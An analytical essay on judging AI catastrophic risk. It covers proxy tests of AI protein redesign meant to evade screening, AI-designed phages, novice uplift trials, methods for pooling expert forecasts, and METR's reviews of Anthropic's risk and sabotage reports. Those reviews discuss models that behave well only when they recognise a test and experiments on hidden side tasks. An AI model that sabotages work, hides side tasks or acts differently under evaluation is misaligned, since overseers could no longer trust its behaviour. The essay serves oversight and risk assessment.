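To find out whether rewritten proteins still work, researchers have to make them. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team that included scientists at NIST and Microsoft, among others, did this with safe proteins in place of hazardous ones. They report in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* that the AI tools could produce proteins with the right predicted shape, but that these did not necessarily keep their activity. They concluded that the tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and evaded screening. Testing the designs also took a lot of time, skill and money, which an attacker would need too.

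The results of a proxy experiment like this one apply to hazardous proteins only by analogy, so their value depends on why the designs failed. If the tools predict a protein's resting shape well but not how it moves, a weakness that the National Academies committee describes, the same fault should affect designs of hazardous proteins. But if the designs failed because the chosen safe proteins are unusually delicate, the result is weak evidence about a sturdier toxin. Researchers can guard against this by using several substitutes, including some that should be easier to rewrite than the dangerous protein. Failure on those easier proteins would be much stronger evidence that the tools would also fail on the dangerous one.

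The word "reliably" also matters, because an unreliable design tool can still be dangerous if the attacker's laboratory can make and test many designs. Evaluating the tool does not measure that capacity. If 2 percent of designs worked (an invented figure), an attacker who could make and test five of them would have about a 10 percent chance of finding a working one. With a hundred, the chance would be about 87 percent.

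Even if all the safe proteins had kept their activity, reviewers would have had good reason to worry about the design stage but would have learned nothing about producing a hazardous protein in quantity or using it against anyone.

The evidence is also ageing, as that study tested models in common use in early 2024, according to its preprint. Much of the original team revisits the question in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They consider the updated software effective against widely used design tools, partly because of the tests on safe proteins. But they expect it to become less effective as those tools improve, because it recognises hazards by their resemblance to known ones. Software that predicts what a protein does would avoid this weakness, but none is ready for use. The team again withheld its supplementary data from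 the public and directed researchers to IBBIS.

### What the National Academies thought was out of reach

Researchers can also use proxy experiments to check experts' claims about what AI cannot do. In March 2025 the National Academies committee, asked whether AI could design a virus, formally concluded only that existing tools could not design replicating, transmissible agents "with epidemic or pandemic potential" that someone could then build. The National Academies summary claimed more broadly that no available tool could design a virus *de novo* (from scratch), and added that no known dataset could train such a tool. The press release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, was looser still and referred to designing a "novel virus".

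Later that year, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California announced that they had used AI to design working viruses, the bacteriophages that CSIS describes. King, Driscoll and colleagues published the full paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, in August 2026. The team used Evo, a model that learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They gave it a natural phage, ΦX174, as a template and trained it further on about 15,000 related sequences.

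According to The New York Times, Evo generated 700,000 candidate genomes, and the team made the 285 that looked most promising. Sixteen worked, and some of those multiplied faster than ΦX174. A mixture of the new phages also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a mixture of ΦX174's natural relatives could not. Doctors might one day use such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

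Whether this contradicts the National Academies depends on which of its statements one takes.

| What the National Academies said AI could not do, or lacked | Does the phage result contradict it? |
|---|---|
| Design a replicating agent with epidemic or pandemic potential that someone could then build | No. The phages infect only bacteria. |
| Design a virus *de novo* | Not on the report's own definition, which is design without an existing example to work from. The team had a template. |
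| Design a "novel virus" | Yes, in the ordinary sense of the words. The phages differ from any known natural ones. |
| Draw on a known dataset that could train such a model | Yes for phages, if "such a model" means one that can design any new virus. No for viruses that cause pandemics. |

The committee's formal conclusion still holds, but a reader who remembers only the press release would think the committee had been plainly wrong. Oliver Crook, an Oxford protein chemist who was not involved in the phage work, told The New York Times that the viruses were not radically new and tended to resemble natural species. His comment supports the distinction between adapting a template and designing from scratch.

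The committee's conclusion has held up better than its reasoning. It had thought existing sequence data were probably insufficient to train a model to design new viral pathogens, because the model would also need data on which sequences produce which traits. For phages, a large collection of sequences, a template and a good way to filter the results turned out to be enough. The committee's argument is still plausible for human viruses, because their ability to spread depends on many interactions with the person infected, but it no longer holds for viral design in general.

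The phrase "no available tool" also made a working virus seem further off than it was. Hie (2025), in *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design*, an appendix to the National Academies report, lists an early version of Evo among existing models. Brian Hie later became the senior author of the phage paper. The model was available to the committee, but nobody had yet trained it further for this purpose and tested hundreds of its designs, so "no tool can do this" described only what people had so far got the tools to do.

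The capability was also easy to miss. Only 16 of the 285 designs worked, or about 5.6 percent. A team that had made only ten would have had a 56 percent chance of all of them failing, and might have concluded that the model could not design a virus.

We can't tell from the phage experiment whether a similar model could design a virus that infects people. The researchers deliberately left viruses of humans, other animals, plants and fungi out of Evo's training data, which is why it can't design them. Someone could train a model without that restriction, but nobody should run the experiments needed to test its designs. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that there is no agreed way to judge the danger of a virus that AI has invented.

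The committee recognized that its assessment might become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which specified developments would lead the government to reassess the risk. One of them was an AI model that "could predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". The report gave no numerical threshold for "predictably", so it is unclear whether 16 successes in 285 attempts would qualify. A trigger like this needs a threshold and a statement of whether viruses that infect only bacteria count.

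### Trials of written plans

Designing a virus requires specialist skills, but AI developers are most concerned about a chatbot helping someone with little training. The natural way to measure this help is a controlled trial, in which the comparison group usually has only the internet.

RAND, an American research institute, published an early exercise of this kind in 2024. Thirty-six people with different levels of expertise worked in small teams to plan a biological attack on paper, and experts scored the plans. Compared with teams that had only the internet, teams with one AI model scored slightly lower and teams with a different model scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so either could easily be due to chance. Participants used the public versions of the models, which often refused to help. With so few teams, the exercise could have detected only a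 very large effect, and the models were far weaker than today's, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

Anthropic got a different answer in 2025, when it asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent on a detailed marking scheme. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, averaged 63 percent, and those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent. Partly because of these results, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards.

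The ratio of 2.5 is imprecise because the groups were small. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way on both the 25 and the 63. If the true averages lay at opposite ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The scores also rate written plans, so their ratio doesn't measure how much more likely a plan is to end in a weapon.

In two trials from 2026, people did better with AI than without it. Anthropic asked 33 biologists with doctorates to write protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those without, though even the best protocol was not fully workable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices answered questions and did coding exercises on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The odds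 of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) of 2.63 to 6.87. The whole range is well above 1, the value that would mean AI made no difference, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

The one exception was a virology test that asked for long written answers. Novices scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it, a difference too small to mean much. AI can therefore help novices with one kind of written task but not another, even when no laboratory work is involved.

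### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most direct evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

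Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included some they did not need, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, so they could not switch to a more favorable one after seeing the results.

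The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants.

Cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body, came closest to showing a significant difference. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent in the internet group. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6 percent of the time, just above the customary limit of 5 percent. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 80 percent against 63 percent. This is only weak evidence that AI helped. With four tasks to compare, luck alone has about a 19 percent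 chance of making at least one look significant, if the tasks are independent. Having AI might also have affected who kept attending.

| Trial | Participants | Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of mixed expertise | Experts' scores for an attack plan | Slightly higher with one model, slightly lower with another | Baseline | Neither difference significant |
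| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Score for an acquisition plan | 63% with Opus 4 | 25% | 13 points either way on each score |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Score for a written protocol | 0.64 | 0.37 | Difference significant |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices | Correct answers on computer tasks | Over 17% | About 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
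| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Ratio of success rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

### Why good plans can fail in the laboratory

AI helped people a great deal with written tasks but did not clearly help them complete the laboratory work, partly because researchers score the two differently. An examiner gives a written plan credit for each correct part, while one wrong part can make an experiment fail. If each step of a 20-step plan independently has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the plan will score 95 percent on average, but the chance that all 20 steps are correct is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

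Another part of the explanation is that many tests of AI models pose questions that experts have written in technical language, and novices are much less able to ask such questions or to catch a wrong answer. METR (2026), in an account by one of the trial's organisers, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

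Unlike a written test, laboratory work also lets people fail and try again. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, so a novice without AI who makes a bad choice on Monday may find out by Thursday and search for a better one. Over eight weeks, this could narrow a gap between novices with and without AI that looks wide in a two-day planning exercise. A trial with expensive materials and only one attempt might find a bigger advantage for AI.

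### What nine successes can rule out

Too few people succeeded in the Active Site trial to show that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, and the comparison could have reversed if two or three people had done slightly better or worse.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If novices with only the internet succeed 6.6 percent of the time, the data fit a true rate with AI of anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 percent. AI could therefore be a serious hindrance, or it could more than double the number of novices who succeed.

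Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Outside forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed than did. The researchers calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and about a 75 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

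The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 percent probability that AI helps at least a little. This is probably the best single estimate of what mid-2025 models did for novices in a laboratory, and it makes a fivefold or tenfold effect on a typical task look unlikely. But the researchers chose this analysis after the main comparison had proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to in advance.

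They also divided the work into 22 steps and found that at 21 of them, more people in the AI group succeeded than in the other group. These results are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already completed the first five. A few people who start well can therefore put their group ahead at every later step. The pattern does suggest that AI helped people begin. Whether that matters for security depends on what would have happened with more time, since someone who had reached the last step after eight weeks might finish in twelve.

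A larger trial would narrow these ranges. At a success rate of 6.6 percent, researchers would need about 760 people in the internet group alone for 50 of them to complete the core tasks, ten times as many as Active Site had in that group. Easier tasks or a longer trial would also produce more successes, though easier tasks would be less like the dangerous work.

### Last year's models

Participants finished their laboratory work in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, after the developers had released newer models. The available models also changed during the trial, with GPT-5 arriving about two-thirds of the way through and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

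The trial can still help us judge a model released in December 2026 if we ask which of the participants' difficulties a better model would remove. Wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials are errors by the model, and newer models probably make fewer of them. Hong and colleagues mention a specialist biology system released since the trial that is much less prone to such errors. But a participant may contaminate a sample however good the advice is. If most people failed because of bad advice, the result is already out of date, but if the main cause was poor lab technique, it may hold for several more generations of models. The published figures do not separate these causes cleanly, partly because participants chose which tasks to spend time on.

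People may also get better at using AI. Everyone had four hours of training before the trial, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. More practice might not have helped much, though, since people who used the models heavily were not significantly more successful at cell culture than those who used them little.

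Recruitment, eight weeks of laboratory work and analysis take longer than the gap between releases, so repeating the trial with each new model is impractical. A developer could instead run a full trial occasionally and use quick tests in between, focusing on the model's errors that held participants back in the last trial. If a new model no longer makes those errors, the old trial's result is probably no longer reassuring, and the developer has a reason to pay for another trial.

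### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that is hard to learn from text. In a laboratory, it includes avoiding contamination and recognising unhealthy cells by eye. People who doubt that chatbots make biological weapons much more likely often argue that the information has long been available, and that amateurs fail because they lack tacit knowledge, which they could acquire only by working beside someone who has it. People who are more worried reply that much of this skill is simply knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down, and that an AI model that can analyse photographs and answer questions all day is a fair substitute for a supervisor.

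The Active Site trial partly supports the doubters. Very few people completed the core tasks, even with models that do very well on written tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group, which could not test them, became more convinced that AI would have helped.

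But the pattern across tasks is the reverse of what one would expect if tacit knowledge were the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed it. Assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right sequences and materials, proved harder than expected.

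The trial therefore counts against the strong claim that novices cannot learn laboratory skills without a teacher. It supports the weaker claim that these skills take time and that most people will not master a whole series of them in eight weeks. Five people completed the core tasks without AI, but the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. An attacker would lack these advantages, and obtaining and setting up a laboratory and materials in secret could be harder than learning to use them.

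The National Academies committee thought that current biological design tools do nothing to ease the physical production of a weapon, but expected that automated laboratories might in future, which could make up for a lack of skill. Some users already have the necessary skills. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts between December 2025 and August 2026 to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with work to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not regard the cases as evidence that Claude was making an attack imminent, but it concluded that groups linked to hostile states were doing significant dual-use research and routinely getting around its access controls.

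A trial with undergraduates doesn't measure how much AI would help a trained virologist, who can both judge a model's advice and carry it out. The need for tacit knowledge would therefore protect the public less, and good advice might help more. Anthropic's trial with 33 biologists suggests that AI improves what experts write. To test safely whether it also improves what they can do in a laboratory, researchers could give experienced scientists an unfamiliar but harmless project and compare those who have AI with those who don't.

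## Expert judgement and external review

Nobody has yet run the trial that would show how much AI helps a trained virologist at the bench, so a developer that needs an answer this month has to ask experts. It may ask them to estimate a probability, such as the chance that a new model leads to an epidemic. It may ask them to check an argument for errors, as the cryptographers did with Anthropic's lattice papers. Or it may ask them to read its whole case and judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

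An expert may be good at one kind of judgement and bad at another. A virologist can spot a wrong protocol in seconds and still be poor at estimating the probability of a rare event. Some of her judgements are also easier to check than others. If she finds an error in an argument, she can point to the line and others can check it. They can't check her estimate of a 0.3 percent yearly risk of catastrophe that way, and a few years without a catastrophe would be little evidence that she is right.

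### What forecasters expected of AI and epidemics

In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction, to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when the institute asked participants to assume that AI models had gained certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

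Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

An error of five years or more is a good reason to distrust the same people's dates for other capabilities. It is a weaker reason to distrust their estimate that the risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, because that estimate depends on how a capability leads to harm, not on how fast AI improves. Still, a developer shouldn't take 1.5 percent as the current risk, because an expert who expected the capability in 2032 may have assumed that other changes, such as automated laboratories, would arrive with it. The best remedy is to ask the same people again once the capability exists.

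The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar with Active Site's laboratory trial of novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A developer can use that forecast to judge in advance roughly how concerned to be about such a result.

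The two studies found errors in opposite directions. Forecasters greatly underestimated how fast models would improve at the written test and greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory. So a developer can't correct for experts' errors by always raising or always lowering their estimates.

After the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's estimates, their own estimates fell within a much narrower range. Some of this narrowing may have come from learning from the results, and some from drifting towards the group. An organiser can separate the two effects by collecting new estimates after showing forecasters the results but before showing them anyone else's estimates.

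### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose three experts put the chance that a model has some dangerous capability at 1, 10 and 50 percent. The ordinary mean is (1 + 10 + 50) / 3, or about 20 percent.

Another method averages the *odds*. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so the three estimates become 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The *geometric mean* of three numbers is the cube root of their product:

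(1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.104

Dividing odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability. Here 0.104/1.104 is about 9 percent, less than half the ordinary mean.

The ordinary mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and you can't tell which. A one-in-three chance that the worried expert is right contributes almost 17 of the 20 points by itself. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts are interpreting the same evidence with some error, since errors in opposite directions then cancel. But each method is sensitive to a different kind of extreme opinion.

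| Estimates | Ordinary mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.001%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 34% | 10% | 18% |

One very confident sceptic can lower the geometric mean of a group's estimates from 9 percent to 1 percent while hardly changing the ordinary mean. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts think. This is a serious weakness when experts are estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and it is a reason to ask anyone who gives a tiny estimate how they got it.

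The geometric mean of odds does have an advantage when new evidence arrives, because it gives the same answer whether the experts update before or after the organiser combines their estimates. Suppose the model fails a good test, which should divide everyone's odds by ten. The geometric mean gives about 1 percent in either order. The ordinary mean gives 3.4 percent if the experts update first and 2.5 percent if the organiser combines first, even though the evidence is the same.

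No kind of average gives the right answer when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 1 percent, and two experts each find something that raises their own estimate to 10 percent. If they found the same thing, the combined estimate should stay at 10 percent. If they found different and independent things, each finding multiplies the odds by 11. The combined odds are then 1/99 × 11 × 11, or about 1.22, which is a probability of about 55 percent, far above either expert's estimate. So we need to know why experts hold their estimates before we can combine them. The three experts in the table may also be answering different questions, if one is thinking of a novice and another of a state laboratory.

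### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

Organisers often give every expert the same weight because they have no fair way to weight them differently. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that bases each expert's weight on how well she answers *seed questions*, which come before the real ones. The organiser knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the expert doesn't. For each one, she gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She chooses the low and high figures so that she sees a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one.

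The organiser scores each expert on calibration and informativeness. *Calibration* measures whether the true answers fall inside her ranges about as often as she said they would. *Informativeness* measures how narrow her ranges are, since she could always be right by making them wide enough. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off. The organiser then uses these weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

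Suppose the truth falls outside an expert's range on four of ten seed questions. If her ranges really had a 90 percent chance of containing the truth, she would miss four or more only about 1.3 percent of the time, so she is probably overconfident. (Cooke's actual test also counts how often the truth falls in each half of the range.) If she is the expert who said 50 percent, and the scores give her no weight and the other two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined estimate falls from 20 percent to 3.7 percent.

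The method needs a decent number of seed questions. Suppose an expert thinks her ranges contain the truth 90 percent of the time, but they do so only 60 percent of the time. She has a 22 percent chance of getting three out of three seed questions right, but only a 0.6 percent chance of getting ten out of ten.

The seed questions used to test experts' forecasting also have to resemble the real question, and there are no past AI-enabled epidemics to ask about. An organiser can ask about laboratory trials instead, such as what share of novices will manage to keep cells alive, but skill at predicting those results may not carry over to predicting what a terrorist will do with a chatbot. Still, the superforecasters' success with the Active Site trial suggests that a qualification in virology is a poor substitute for a record of good predictions, so choosing experts by even imperfect seed questions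 is probably better than choosing them by their titles.

### A survey of sixteen employees

The best public examples of judging a developer's case are the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. One review examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

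METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey's design. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40 percent would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was one in a thousand. Staff also read on the form that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and that the questions concerned capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

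Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up only with those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original report. Its more useful finding was that Anthropic's method could not have established its conclusion and might fail on the next model.

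METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one allowing for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Neither change makes the survey better evidence, and METR's objection to the 50 percent option remains in both versions.

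METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misbehaviour. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, saw a draft of the company's internal review, and got replies to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It mainly doubted the tests that tempt the model to misbehave, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

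Some of what METR learned was not in the public report. Anthropic told it privately that an experiment on carrying out hidden side tasks had faults, and that the model was probably worse at these tasks than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults. This response seems right, because even a reassuring correction is evidence that the developer's own checks missed an error before publication.

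Both reviews also rely on people having used Opus 4.6 for weeks or months without a major incident. METR acknowledged that it would otherwise have been less confident about sabotage. No such record exists before a model is released, and one never exists for a model that a company keeps for its own staff. METR's agreement in the spring is therefore a poor guide to what the same reviewers could conclude when a developer has to decide.

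### More access, more redactions

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because one capability threshold in Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026) is AI doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. METR also read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

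In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had objected in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research without fully automating it, and by the autumn this was the main question.

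A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the speed-up directly. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team spent 11 weeks studying scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

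These reviewers had far more access than those in the spring but could show readers less of what they had seen. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been removed. In a passage quoted by Brinsa, it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An outsider can redo the benchmark analysis and get a range that includes the possibility of almost no acceleration, but the case for "about twice" rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

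Reviewers don't automatically get more access from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. It deserves less weight than the November studies, even though the same organisation wrote those too.

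### When a favourable review should reassure anyone

A review that finds no serious problem should be treated like a negative test result. It should reassure us only to the extent that the reviewer would probably have objected if the conclusion were wrong.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a developer's conclusion is wrong. To report the problem, a reviewer must be able to recognise it, see the material that contains it, have time to reach it, be willing to criticise the developer, and be free to publish. If each of these conditions has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the others, all five hold only 33 percent of the time. Suppose also that she raises a false objection to a sound conclusion 10 percent of the time. A favourable review then lowers the chance that the conclusion is wrong only from 20 percent to 16 percent. If each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding,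 a favourable review lowers it to 6 percent. A review can therefore be fairly good in every respect and still provide little evidence, and one condition that is very unlikely to hold is enough to make a review uninformative.

That gives five of the conditions in the table below. The other two concern what happens after a reviewer raises an objection. If one reviewer out of six finds the flaw and the team publishes only its majority view, the public never hears of it. If the developer can ignore a published objection, it may change nothing.

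| Condition | What goes wrong without it | METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant skill | The reviewer doesn't recognise the flaw | Strong on AI research, limited on weapons and hacking |
| Independence | She notices it and plays it down | No payment, but free use of models and a need for cooperation |
| Access | The flaw is in material she never sees | From one internal report to 11 weeks of company data |
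| Time | She checks only the easy parts | Two weeks to a first draft in February, 11 weeks in the autumn |
| Freedom to publish | Nobody outside hears of it | Anthropic could veto the reviews of March, May and October; in November it could redact non-public information |
| Recorded dissent | A lone objector disappears into the consensus | The November team disclosed that it was not unanimous |
| A duty to answer | The objection changes nothing | Anthropic revised its sabotage report, but kept the survey as evidence |

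Anthropic never used its veto, and the only change it required in March was to one sentence about training. The veto could still do harm, because a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked, and the public can't see that happen.

Recorded dissent also has to be specific. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' study and thought Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. METR officially described crossing the early warning threshold as plausible. Readers learn more from seeing both views and the reasons for them than from a compromise between them.

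A duty for developers to answer reviewers' objections would be easy to write down. The developer would publish a reply to each objection, accept or reject it, and state what it changed. OpenAI came fairly close with gpt-oss by disclosing which of its reviewers' 22 recommendations it had adopted. But a reviewer can hold a developer to an answer only if the original claim was definite. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. METR had the same complaint about Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic gave few predictions of long tasks that the model would fail. A reviewer could have tested such predictions by trying the tasks.

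### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays

A developer that picks its own reviewers can pick agreeable ones, or hire several and publicise the most favourable review. If five reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of missing a serious flaw, and they err independently, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will miss it. The public should therefore know about every review a developer commissions, including those it doesn't publish.

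Anthropic gave part of this choice to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint members of its board. Under version 3.2 of the company's policy, in force since 29 April 2026, the Trust can request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic selects the reviewers subject to the Trust's approval. The company must also brief the Trust regularly. The trustees can refuse a reviewer who looks too friendly, but they can't appoint a critic whom Anthropic would rather avoid. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thought that it should at least do so next time.

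Money is the obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, and turns down donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It does use a large amount of free computing on those companies' models.

Dependence on access is harder to avoid. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator that wants to see OpenAI's or Anthropic's next model before release has to stay on good enough terms with the company. This hasn't stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings, such as the verdict on the staff survey. But a reviewer with a legal right of access wouldn't have to worry that criticizing one model would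 keep it from seeing the next.

In September 2026 GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, proposed embedded assessments, in which outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic moved in that direction the next month, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include having expertise and holding no equity in the company.

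Embedding assessors in a company helps most with evidence that the company would not think to hand over. A reviewer working from a report can find gaps in its argument, but an assessor who sits in on meetings may learn of an experiment that went badly and was left out of the report. However, embedded assessors will come to know and probably like the people they are assessing, and may adopt their view of what is normal. Rotating the assessors would help with this. Embedded assessors will also see more trade secrets, which gives the company more reasons to redact. To address this, the company could let a few outsiders with no link to the assessors read the full evidence and state publicly whether the redacted summary is fair.

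Government reviewers could assess a model without waiting for the developer to invite them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposed US framework that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before each release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish on time. The institute also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

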